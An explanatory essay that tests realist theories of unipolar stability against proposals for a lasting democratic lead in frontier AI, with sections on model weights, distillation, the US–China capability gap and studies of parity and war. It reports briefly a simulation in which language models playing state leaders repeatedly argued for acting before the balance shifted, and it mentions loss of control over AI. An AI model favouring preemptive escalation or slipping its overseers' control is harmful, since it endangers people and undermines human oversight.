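# Unipolar stability and proposals for a lasting democratic lead in AI

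## Poles, preponderance and what a lead in AI consists of

Unipolar stability is the idea in international relations that great powers fight each other less when one state is far stronger than all the rest. Its main advocates are realists, scholars who explain what states do chiefly by how much power each has and the absence of any government above them. William Wohlforth made the best-known case for it in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), arguing that the unipolar world that followed the Soviet collapse was durable and peaceful.

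A similar hope now appears in proposals about artificial intelligence, several of which call on democracies to lead in the most capable AI systems by a margin that authoritarian rivals, above all China, cannot close. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, puts the achievable lead at 12 to 24 months. Words such as "power", "lead" and "stability" have different meanings in the two debates, and whether the older argument supports the newer plans depends partly on those differences.

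### Polarity, preponderance and parity

*Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses the standard definition of a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their ends and that excels in every component of power. The components are population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and competent institutions. A unipolar system has one pole, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. According to the paper, most scholars agree that the world had at least four poles before 1945, two by about 1950 (the United States and the Soviet Union) and one by the 1990s.

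In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro uses the requirement to excel in every component to rule out two cases that look unipolar. Napoleonic France might have dominated the European continent, but it was no match for the British navy. The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world from 1945 to 1949, but this monopoly on the most advanced weapon of the day did not make the system unipolar, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

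Preponderance is a margin of power so large that no rival could expect to win a contest with the leader. The United States after the Cold War is the usual example. According to figures collected by Ikenberry and colleagues, in 2006 it produced 27.5% of world output at market prices and accounted for 46% of world military spending, which took about 4% of its GDP. Its spending on military research in 2004 was more than six times that of Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined.

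Even so, a preponderant state cannot do whatever it likes. Monteiro uses "major powers" for states that cannot project force across the world as the leader can but have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. He counts every nuclear-armed state other than the United States as a major power, including North Korea. The United States could not safely attack these states, even though they could not hope to replace it at the top of the system. Unipolarity describes how resources are distributed, not how much influence they give the leader. If a leader were strong enough to control the foreign policy of all other states, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system hierarchical.

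Parity is rough equality of power between two rivals. It is easy to confuse with bipolarity, which requires only that two states be much more powerful than the others. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out that Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles although each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time. The Soviet economy never came close to matching the American one, but the two countries did reach parity in long-range nuclear weapons around the start of the 1970s.

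### Two meanings of "stability"

Scholars have used "stability" to mean durability (how long a distribution of power lasts), peacefulness (how little war occurs while it lasts), or both. Monteiro traces the confusion to Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the structural branch of realism. In a 1964 essay, Waltz counted a system as stable if it endured and adjusted peacefully. By 1979 he had dropped peace from the definition, and in 1993 he wrote that combining peace with durability had been a mistake. Wohlforth then returned to the 1964 definition for his own argument, while Monteiro stopped using the word.

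European history shows that durability and peace do not always go together. A system of several great powers lasted from the seventeenth century to 1945, but its wars included the Seven Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. The settlement that followed Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo in 1815 was peaceful but short. The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014) recounts that the victors did not return to their old rivalries. No great power fought another until 1854, when Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea. Europe had several poles before, during and after those four decades, so the number of poles cannot by itself explain the peace.

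Anyone who claims that a system is peaceful also has to specify whose wars they mean. In a world with only one great power, war between great powers is impossible by definition. Monteiro accepts this and examines the wars that remain possible, such as those between the leader and a weaker state or between two weaker states.

### Balancing and the security dilemma

States that face a stronger one can try to build a counterweight, which realists call balancing. External balancing means forming alliances, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon. Internal balancing means building up one's own power through a larger army, a faster-growing economy or new weapons, and it includes copying or stealing the stronger state's technology. Waltz (2000) treats a state's own efforts and its alliances as its two means of security. Preponderance makes alliances less useful, because the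 available partners may be too weak to matter even together. Ikenberry and colleagues judged in 2009 that no combination of other states could send a major force outside its own region without American help. Weaker states in that position have to rely mostly on internal balancing, which is usually slow and expensive. Successful theft makes it faster and cheaper, since the thief skips research the leader has already paid for.

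The security dilemma arises because states cannot be sure of each other's intentions. When one state arms to feel safer, its neighbor cannot tell whether the weapons are for defense or attack, and arms in turn. Both may end up less secure even if neither wanted a war. Before 1914 Germany built a battle fleet, Britain saw it as a threat to the sea routes that carried its food, and the two spent a decade competing to build more warships. A large lead creates the same uncertainty. The weaker side cannot verify that the leader will use its advantage only defensively, and the leader cannot know whether a rival that is catching up will stop at parity. Robert Jervis, whose work Ikenberry and colleagues summarize, argued that a state's fears tend to grow along with its capabilities, so great strength may not reassure the leader.

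### What goes into a frontier model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developing them takes specialized chips, data, training methods and skilled researchers. A model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. During training, a program running on thousands of chips processes text, computer code and other data, and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that data well. Further training rewards the model for solving problems and following instructions. The finished numbers are called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

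Anthropic ranks computing power ("compute") first among these inputs, arguing that talent, data and clever methods achieve little without enough of it. Developers need chips both to train a model and to serve it to users. Anthropic has an interest in this ranking because it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for tighter controls on chip exports, but the ranking is supported by the past decade, when models improved as the compute behind them grew. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), an overview for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI chip-cluster performance as of May 2025 and China 15%. But China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, though many of the best go to work in the United States.

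A rival can copy this work in several ways, and they differ in what the rival gains.

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. The weights are a file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with the training run that produced it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download the model, run it and build on it, as Epoch AI explains in *Open-weight models*. A thief could do much the same with a private model, and could also strip out its safeguards. But the thief would not get the developer's later improvements, would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, and would not find instructions in the file for making its successor.

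A rival can distill a model without stealing its weights. It sends the model a great many questions through ordinary paid or free access and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing it on a large scale without permission. Distillation gives the rival's model some of the original's abilities, but the rival needs a reasonably good model to start from and access to the one it wants to distill.

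Training methods are harder to steal whole than model weights. They consist of code, recipes for preparing data, results of failed and successful experiments, and much that researchers carry in their heads, so they can leak through a hacked server or an employee who changes jobs. A rival that obtains them still needs its own chips and data to train a model, but it can use what it has learned in every model it trains afterwards. Stolen methods can therefore speed up the trailing side's progress from then on, whereas stolen weights shorten the lead only once.

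### Why a lead is a number of months

From here on, an AI lead means the time the trailing side needs to match what the leader's best models can do today. Time is a better unit than test scores because a score gap does not show how hard it is to close. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models, a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Even a gap that small may take the trailing developer half a year to close, and that delay may matter a great deal if the leader's newest model has military value.

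Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates how many months Chinese models trail American ones. It uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and counts back to the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. In early December 2025, the best Chinese score was about 145. The leading American model had passed that level in April, when OpenAI released o3, which scored about 147, so the gap was nearly eight months. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

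These figures are less certain than they look. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier moves in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes that the measured gap depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models, deliberately or not, to public questions. Open-weight models are a fair stand-in for Chinese ones here, since nearly all the leading Chinese models in Epoch AI's comparison were open-weight and the leading American ones were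 closed. These comparisons also omit unreleased models.

The capability gap represented by a one-month lead also depends on the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 14 index points a year after the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. At that pace, a gap of 8 points would amount to almost seven months. But when Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models in 2026, it found an average gap of 8 points and only four months. The two calculations may not be strictly comparable, but the simplest explanation is that progress at the frontier had sped up. If so, a leader can stay the same number of months ahead while its lead in capability grows.

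Epoch AI measures the gap by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. That is a good guide to how long the follower will need to catch up only if the follower has to do the work itself. A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best model would close a seven-month gap in days, at least for that model.

### From a lead in models to national power

Segal calls the AI world bipolar, with the United States and China far ahead of everyone else. This describes only one technology, while a pole in the realist sense has to excel across the board. A country could have the best models and still lag in shipbuilding or in the number of soldiers it could field. It could also fail to use its models well. Segal reports that middle powers such as Japan, India and the EU hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Anthropic lists four fronts of competition: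 the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political resilience during the economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. China already leads in AI publications and in robots, according to Caixin Global.

Private companies, rather than the government, do most of the work behind the American lead in AI. Segal compares the $109 billion that they invested in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defense AI research in fiscal year 2025. The British state owned the Royal Navy before 1914, but the American government has to negotiate with companies over how it uses their AI. In late 2025 and early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated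 the company a supply chain risk.

Advocates of a lasting lead reply that AI differs from other technologies because it speeds up their development. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would widen into a lead in national security technology as a whole. If that is right, a lead in models could in time become preponderance. The proposals depend heavily on this forecast.

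Even if the forecast comes true and a group of democracies gains a lead that no rival can match by its own efforts, the group's most valuable product would still be a file that someone could copy. The trailing country would have strong reasons to try. This leaves open whether theft would undo a stabilizing lead, and whether such a lead would be stabilizing for the trailing side in the first place.

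## The argument that a unipolar world is peaceful

In the 1990s most realists thought that unipolarity would soon end and would breed conflict while it lasted. The columnist Charles Krauthammer had called it a "unipolar moment", and Waltz expected new great powers to bring it to a close. Wohlforth disputed both halves of this view in 1999. His argument has four premises:

1. The leading state is far ahead of all others in every element of power at once.
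2. No other state can therefore expect to win a war or a long rivalry against it, so none competes with it to lead the system.
3. The leader has the means and the motive to dampen security competition among the other major powers.
4. Other states cannot restore a balance, by arming or by forming alliances, at a price they are willing to pay.

He argues that unipolarity is peaceful because it ends rivalry for leadership and reduces competition among the other powers, and that it is durable because those powers face barriers to balancing against the leader. Both arguments depend on the leader's wide margin of power, but either could hold if the other failed.

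### A lead in everything at once

Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, measured the United States' lead over other powers. The country was about to spend more on defense than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, and it spent three times as much on military research as the next six powers. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, then the second largest. US military spending was 3.5% of GDP.

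Earlier leaders had been strong at sea and in commerce, or strong on land, but never both. Nineteenth-century Britain had the leading navy and the most trade, but France and Russia outspent it and had larger armies. By the early 1870s, the American economy was as big as Britain's.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington objected in 1999 that the United States could not settle major international problems alone, and he made that ability part of his definition of unipolarity. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that nobody would have thought of applying such a test to any earlier power. The reply works as a point about definitions, because scholars usually define poles by their resources. But it creates a problem for Wohlforth, because if great resources do not bring control over events, a wide lead in resources does not by itself show that the leader can keep other states from fighting.

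### Why no state would compete to lead

Like Wohlforth, an older body of theory links unequal power to peace. Robert Gilpin, a realist at Princeton, argued that fundamental changes in the international system cause the great wars over who will lead it. He took this idea from Thucydides, the ancient historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In his account, a stable system can change as long as the changes do not threaten the dominant states' vital interests. It becomes unstable when one state grows so much faster than the others that the old ranking no longer matches the distribution of power.

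A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler developed a related account, power transition theory, in *The War Ledger* (1980). They pictured world politics as a pyramid with a dominant state at the top, which shapes the rules to suit itself. War becomes likely when a large state that dislikes those rules becomes nearly as powerful as the dominant one. Until then the leader has little to fear, because the challenger would lose. Near parity the challenger has a real chance of winning, and the leader may prefer to fight before it falls behind. States gain power mainly through their own economic and political development, so alliances matter less in this theory than in balance-of-power theory.

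*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested whether language models reason this way when they play the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. In every power transition game, the models wrote about a closing window of opportunity and acting before the balance shifted. This is weak evidence about real states, because the theory was probably in the models' training data and the rising side was told in the scenario that its chance might not come again.

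Wohlforth applied the theory to the 1990s and was optimistic, because no challenger was anywhere near parity. "Two states measured up in 1990. One is gone," he wrote, in a passage that Monteiro quotes. Brooks and Wohlforth added that if no state tried to balance, the miscalculations and arms races that usually accompany such attempts would disappear. In 2009 Wohlforth argued that unipolarity also reduces conflict over status, because states have less reason to fight over their rank when the ranking is clear. He admitted that a conclusive test may be impossible because the wish for status is so mixed up with other aims.

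Monteiro accepts that rivalry for leadership is absent but thinks this is little evidence that a unipolar world is peaceful. A serious competitor to the leader would be a sign that unipolarity was already ending, so the absence of one bears on how long unipolarity will last.

Nuclear weapons could also explain the peace among great powers, since they make war between them suicidal whether or not one state is dominant. A defender of Wohlforth can answer that both superpowers had nuclear weapons during the Cold War, yet they spent four decades in an armed rivalry, with dangerous crises over Berlin and Cuba. Nuclear deterrence may explain why those crises did not end in war, but it does not explain why no comparable rivalry followed in the 1990s.

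The same theory gives much less reason to expect peace when the lead narrows. A survey of studies of great-power transitions since 1500, published by the US National Defense University's press, found that the vast majority of these transitions involved war between great powers (NDU Press, 2020). Anyone who relies on preponderance for peace therefore also has to consider what happens if the leading state loses it.

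### Why the other major powers would compete less

The security dilemma between neighbors eases if a much stronger state guarantees their safety. Wohlforth added that once the leading state took sides, there would be little doubt about who would win, so the others would gain little by starting a quarrel. He limited the claim to major powers and said it applied less strongly to regional rivals and to weak states without close ties to the leading state.

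Waltz, who rejected Wohlforth's conclusion, gave one of the better examples of the mechanism. NATO lost its enemy when the Soviet Union fell, but it kept reducing tension among its members, which Waltz credited to the United States. European governments would accept American leadership but not leadership by one of their neighbors. Brooks, Wohlforth and G. John Ikenberry later described the leader's role as reassurance, deterrence and active management, in a passage that a critic at the Cato Institute quotes.

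But strength does not oblige a state to do this work. Waltz argued that the Soviet threat had kept American policy constant, and that without a threat it would become capricious. His example was Bosnia, where by his account the United States failed to respond to genocide until Senator Robert Dole made the war an issue in the coming presidential election. Robert Jervis argued in *Unipolarity* (2009) that a sole great power may also try to expand instead of maintaining the system as it is.

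Wohlforth conceded much of this. In 1999 he had already named American withdrawal from world affairs as the principal threat to the unipolar order. In a later discussion of Monteiro's work on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, he agreed that his argument was incomplete. It also needed the leading state's decision to provide security in the most important regions to explain the low level of conflict among major powers. On this revised account, peace depends on both the distribution of power and a policy that voters or a new president can reverse.

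### Why a counterweight would not form

Balance-of-power theory treats concentrated power as the danger. Waltz compared it to unchecked power within a country, which the American founders feared no matter who held it. A dominant state may sincerely believe that it acts for peace and justice, but it defines those words to its own liking. Even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it may do later. They arm or form alliances until the balance returns, as European states did against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Another reason Waltz expected the unipolar era to be short is that dominant powers wear themselves out by taking on too many tasks abroad.

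Wohlforth answered that balancing becomes harder as the lead grows, and that beyond some threshold it is not worth attempting. Geography makes it harder still. China, Russia, Japan and Germany live close to one another, so any of them that armed heavily enough to challenge the United States would first alarm its neighbors, who would arm in response. The United States lies behind two oceans, which makes it both less vulnerable and less threatening. An opposing alliance would have to coordinate several governments against a single one that could watch the alliance form.

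Brooks and Wohlforth also pointed out that the coalitions in Waltz's examples had formed to stop a state that was still rising. They knew of no case in which weaker powers had joined to topple a leader already in place. Events up to 2002 supported their view. Most major powers had cut military spending relative to GDP since 1995, and the "strategic partnership" between Russia and China was little more than sales of weapons that mostly dated from Soviet research. The United States was not obviously exhausting itself either. According to Ikenberry and colleagues, it had spent nearly 10% of GDP on defense in the peak years of the Cold War, almost three times the share in 2002.

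In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Christopher Layne admitted that he and Waltz had been wrong to predict a quick return to a world with several great powers. The likely challengers had problems at home, and many states felt drawn to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. He also accepted that an established leader is harder to balance against than a rising one.

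Layne still held that other states had good reason to fear American power. Realists such as Stephen Walt had argued that states balance against threats, and that a strong but distant country with moderate aims need not seem threatening. Layne replied that power and threat cannot be separated in this way when there is only one great power. When there are several, a state that misjudges a rival's intentions can find allies or leave the problem to another state, but under a single great power it can do neither, so it has to plan for what that power could do.

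Layne also thought his opponents were looking for the wrong evidence, because states might be balancing even though no new balance had yet appeared. Some American allies did not fear an American attack but were building up their forces so that they could act independently, which he called "leash-slipping". China was doing what he called economic prebalancing, which means closing the economic and technological gap before starting an arms race.

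Waltz conceded that his version of the theory could predict that a balance would return but not when, which makes it hard to refute however long unipolarity lasts. He was more specific about China, which he expected to become a great power if it stayed united and competent. That forecast has held up well. So has the forecast that no grand alliance would form against the United States, and Jervis argued that standard balance-of-power theory never implied one. It is still unclear whether a single large state can catch up through internal balancing.

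### Whether the world is still unipolar

In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth returned to the subject in *The Myth of Multipolarity*. They accepted that American power had diminished after the financial crisis and the failed interventions in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that the United States was no longer far ahead on every measure. But they still placed it "safely above China" and argued that other countries were not seriously balancing against it.

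In *The Long Unipolar Moment?*, a published exchange with the two authors, Shifrinson (2023) replied that a pole needs only enough economic, military and diplomatic weight to affect the decisions of other leading states and to make a good showing against them in war. China meets that standard, since it can produce large amounts of "good enough" technology without leading the field. Shifrinson also saw balancing in American officials' efforts to recruit India and Japan against China, and noted that many experts doubted the United States could meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once.

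Brooks and Wohlforth answered that many states would meet such a low threshold, perhaps even Ukraine. They also argue that economic size has become a less reliable guide to military strength. Wohlforth argues in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* that modern weapons are far harder to develop than those of the mid-twentieth century, and that China is poorer relative to the United States than the Soviet Union was at its Cold War peak.

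Other critics questioned what should count as a pole. In the same exchange, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former State Department official, proposed counting the European Union as one. Its economy was $17.8 trillion, compared with $19.4 trillion for China and $26.9 trillion for the United States, and its members' defense spending was close to China's. The Danish scholar Peter Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025), concludes that the United States and China now form an emerging two-power system.

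Much of this dispute is about how large a lead makes a system unipolar. Ikenberry and colleagues point out that real systems only approximate the theoretical types, and that the theory's predictions become more reliable the further the leader stands above everyone else. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves say that the margin has shrunk. If Shifrinson is right that the United States now has to choose which regions to defend, China might reasonably hope to win a contest close to its own coast, and Wohlforth's case for peace is weaker than it was in 1999, whatever the system is called. Advocates of an AI lead would then be trying to rebuild a margin that Wohlforth could assume.

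### What one technology would have to do

In power transition theory, national power comes from population, economic output and the government's political capacity. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI affects all three, so scholars should not treat it as just another weapon or industry. For example, AI that did the work of millions of people could make up for a shrinking labor force. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how large the effect would be.

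Wohlforth's reasoning would apply only if a lead in AI models became a lead in every element of power. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, warns that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, would not automatically bring such a lead. Loss of control over the AI or political upheaval at home could even weaken the country that built it. Ding (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, argues that technologies with many uses shift economic power chiefly as they spread through an economy, so a country that adopts them quickly could gain on one that invented them but was slow to adopt them.

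Even a large economic gain might not restore the United States' earlier lead over China. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Transition*, modeled a future in which capital's share of income, their stand-in for automation, grows ten times faster than it has recently. With 2024 population trends, the United States would produce 25.3% of world output in 2100 and China 16.9%. They describe this as lasting American economic hegemony, but American output would be only about one and a half times China's. In 2006 it was about five times China's at market prices, and more than twice China's after adjusting for differences in the cost of living.

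The lead would also have to be expensive to match. Wohlforth's case for durability assumes that the leading state has passed the threshold at which balancing against it becomes prohibitively expensive. The American lead consisted of things that took decades to build, such as fleets, laboratories and a large, rich population. Model weights, by contrast, can be stolen, and every successful theft would make balancing less expensive.

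Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the United States had an advantage because one government commanded all of its power, while any opponents would have to coordinate. An AI lead held by a group of democracies would reverse this, because several governments would have to agree on a policy and private companies would own most of the technology.

The leader would have to give other major powers reasons to accept its position, as American protection and trade did after 1991. Cai (2025), in *Beyond the Thucydides Trap?*, expects AI to sharpen the rivalry between China and the United States, but also sees restraints in shared supply chains, shared risks and ties among researchers. A strategy that denies China advanced chips would preserve the lead partly by cutting some of those connections.

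The hardest condition to meet is about how the lead arises. The United States became the sole great power because its rival collapsed. A lead gained through rapid progress in AI would shift power suddenly, and Gilpin, Organski and Kugler expect such shifts to cause wars. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy. That would go beyond the unipolarity Wohlforth described, in which Russia and China could accept American primacy partly because their nuclear weapons still protected them from conquest. His argument offers no reason for the trailing side to accept an AI lead that it expects to remove that protection.

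## What the record of wars shows about equal and unequal power

Wohlforth and the power transition theorists both expect great powers to fight less when one state is far ahead of the rest. Their claim is hard to test because wars between great powers are rare. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts an average of one per decade over the past five centuries, but only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War, though American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, the peace among great powers had lasted more than four decades. Meanwhile, war had shifted away from Europe and the great powers, toward other regions, weaker states and civil conflicts.

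### Studies of whole systems

In 1972, J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey tested the claim by examining whether the major powers, taken as a group, fought more when power was spread evenly or when a few states held most of it. Their study covered the years 1820 to 1965. They estimated each power's share of the group's total population, industry and military strength, and turned the shares into an index of concentration. The index is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one of them has everything. If one of five powers had 40% and the other four had 15% each, the index would be 0.25.

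*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996) summarizes the study as finding that an even distribution of power was more stable in the nineteenth century and preponderance was more stable in the twentieth. No theory in the debate had predicted a reversal. The twentieth-century result also depends heavily on the two world wars, which account for most of the fighting among major powers in that period.

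Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that wars were most frequent at middling levels of concentration and less frequent at both ends, whereas earlier scholars had looked for a straight-line relationship. Such a curve could explain the reversal between the centuries if the nineteenth century lay mostly on its rising side and the twentieth mostly on its falling side. Mansfield also split concentration into the number of major powers and the inequality among them, and found that the effect of each depended on the level of the other.

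The curve is a problem for anyone who wants to move from rough equality to preponderance, because the route passes through the range where wars were most common. A leader whose margin is shrinking faces the same problem. But Mansfield's result describes how often wars broke out at different levels of concentration, not what happened to individual states as they gained or lost power.

Wayman's 1984 study *Bipolarity and War* distinguishes the concentration of power in two states from the division of states into two hostile blocs, two conditions that scholars had often lumped together. In data from 1815 to 1965, concentrated power was associated with smaller wars in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Hostile blocs were associated with more war, but only in the twentieth century.

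Wayman's explanation is that a great power that is strong enough on its own can restrain or abandon a reckless ally. In 1914 Germany had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, and backed it against Serbia for fear of losing it. In 1956 the United States could force Britain and France to give up their seizure of the Suez Canal. The finding concerns the size of wars once they have started. Wayman's main example of concentrated power is the Cold War, when there were two superpowers, so the finding supports Waltz's preference for bipolarity at least as much as it supports Wohlforth.

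None of these three studies could include the years after 1991. They show what happened as power became more or less concentrated among several great powers, so applying them to unipolarity means extrapolating beyond their data.

### Studies of pairs of states

Other scholars compare pairs of states, recording how equal in power the two were in a given year and whether they got into a dispute or a war. This gives them far more cases, but their results conflict too. According to Powell's survey, Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found that an even distribution of power was more stable, while Woosang Kim and William Moul found the opposite. Zeev Maoz found no significant relationship, and neither did Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman. They may disagree partly because they studied different things. Moul, for example, examined which serious disputes among European great powers escalated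 to war, rather than why the disputes arose.

Scholars in the tradition of Organski and Kugler treat the link between parity and war as their central result. *Parity and War*, a 1996 collection edited by Kugler and Douglas Lemke, adds a condition: a preponderant state preserves peace when it supports the status quo. The claim does not cover a dominant state that wants to rewrite the rules.

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, makes the most damaging criticism of this work. States tend to enter the international system in regional clusters, and the states in a cluster develop under similar conditions. Two colonies that gain independence in the same decade, for instance, may be about equally strong and share an unsettled border. Their relative strength then changes little. If they fight, a statistician will find conflict between equals even if the border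 was the cause. Gibler tried several measures of the conditions under which states entered the system, and each one alone removed the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no relationship between parity and the wars of that period.

Gibler's result removes much of the evidence that parity is dangerous, at least for pairs of states in general, but it does not show that preponderance is dangerous. Power transition theory was originally about great-power rivals, which are a small and unusual subset of those pairs.

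According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars have not agreed on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarized disputes, and they have tended to overlook distance. A state loses strength as it sends its forces farther from home, so national totals can misrepresent the balance where two states would fight. The United States may be well ahead of China overall but much closer to parity near Taiwan.

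### Why the two kinds of study can disagree

Even if unequal pairs of states fight less, a system with one dominant state could still be violent, because most of its pairs do not include that state. Five powers form ten pairs, and only four of those include the strongest power. If that power doubles its strength, the balance changes in those four pairs but not in the other six. The other six become more peaceful only if the strongest power intervenes to keep the peace, so Wohlforth's argument depends on the leader being active as well as strong.

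A state's growth also affects its risk of war in two opposing ways. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War: Preponderance May Pacify, but Power Kills*, argues that larger and more powerful countries have both more ability and stronger incentives to engage in military conflicts. As a state grows, each weaker country has less reason to fight it, but the state itself can reach more countries and has interests in more places. The risk of war between the strongest state and any one weaker country may therefore fall while the strongest state still takes part in more wars than any other.

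Powell argues that the results conflict because most studies left out an essential factor, how much each side already has. He models two states bargaining over a piece of territory. The first state would win a war with probability *p* and already holds a share *q* of the territory. Each state can propose a new division, accept or reject the other's proposal, or attack. Both know *p* and *q*, but neither knows how costly the other would find a war.

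When *p* equals *q*, neither side can expect to gain enough from fighting to cover the cost, and the probability of war is zero. When they differ, one state is stronger than its share reflects and may threaten to fight for more. Its opponent then has to decide how much to concede. A generous offer makes an attack less likely but gives more away, so the opponent sometimes gambles on a smaller offer and gets a war. If each side thinks the other's cost of fighting could be anything from zero to the full value of the territory, with every amount equally likely, the probability of war is

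|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

as long as the gap between *p* and *q* is no more than one half. For larger gaps it stays at one quarter.

In this model, a state with an 80% chance of winning that already holds 80% of the territory faces no risk of war. If its rival were equally strong and the division were still 80 to 20, the gap would be 0.3 and the probability of war 21%. It would also be 21% if the state had an 80% chance of winning but held only half the territory. War becomes likely when power and benefits are mismatched, so both parity and preponderance can be peaceful or dangerous.

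This helps explain a long-running disagreement about weak states. Organski argued that preponderance brings peace because a weak state would be foolish to fight. Arnold Wolfers, writing in the balance-of-power tradition, thought a balance was safer because it restrains every state. Powell shows that both effects operate at once. A weaker state is more likely to accept any given demand, but a stronger rival will demand more.

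The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumption about costs, but the zero at *p* = *q* does not, as long as neither state enjoys taking risks. The model is also limited to two states, wars that end in total victory for one of them, and a balance of power that stays fixed while they bargain. Because the balance stays fixed, the model can be used to compare the situations before and after a shift in power, but it does not show how states behave when they see a shift coming.

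Some direct evidence supports the main idea. *Power, territory, and interstate conflict* reports that when the weaker of two states holds disputed land, conflict becomes more likely as the stronger state grows more powerful. The broader claim remains hard to test because, as Powell admits, nobody has a good general measure of how satisfied states are with what they have.

His model also suggests why the Soviet collapse was so peaceful. Power and benefits changed almost together, because Moscow gave up control of Eastern Europe at about the time it lost the strength to keep it. A sudden technical advance would change the balance of power but leave the division of benefits unchanged.

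### Monteiro's case against the unipolar peace

When Monteiro wrote "Unrest Assured", scholars had spent two decades debating how long unipolarity would last but had hardly asked whether it was peaceful. By his count, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. It had fought over Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. Those two decades made up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war.

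He then compared the period with earlier ones, using a standard list of wars between states since 1816. His unit is the great-power year, so six great powers add six units every calendar year.

| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share of great-power years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
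| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

Unipolarity was by far the most warlike of the three systems on both measures. Monteiro's figures include every war that involved a great power, and under unipolarity the opponents were all weaker states.

His explanation starts with weak states, which have no alternative protector when there is only one great power. In earlier systems, a weak state that quarreled with one great power could look to another for protection. Local disputes could then draw in great powers on both sides, which made the disputes dangerous but also gave great powers a reason for caution. Under unipolarity, states with nuclear weapons can protect themselves, and most of the others go along with the leading state. A few resist, often because the leading state protects a neighbor against which they have a grievance.

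Monteiro calls these states "recalcitrant minor powers" and describes their position as "extreme self-help". They cannot deter the leading state, cannot be sure what it wants, and have no ally strong enough to stop it, so they try to arm, preferably with nuclear weapons. Weakness does not always make such states cautious. Monteiro notes that Japan in 1941 and Egypt and Syria in 1973 knowingly attacked stronger enemies because they found the existing situation unacceptable.

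What follows depends on which of three strategies the leading state chooses. It can choose differently in different regions.

**Defensive dominance** means keeping borders, alignments and the distribution of power as they are. It can lead to war if a weak state tries to arm and the leading state attacks before it succeeds, or if a weak state makes a change that it wrongly expects the leading state to tolerate. Monteiro's example of the second is Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, when Saddam Hussein misjudged how the United States would respond and the Soviet Union was in no position to help him. "We don't have a patron anymore," his foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said afterwards. Serbia made a similar misjudgment over Kosovo in 1999. It hoped for help from Russia, which eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

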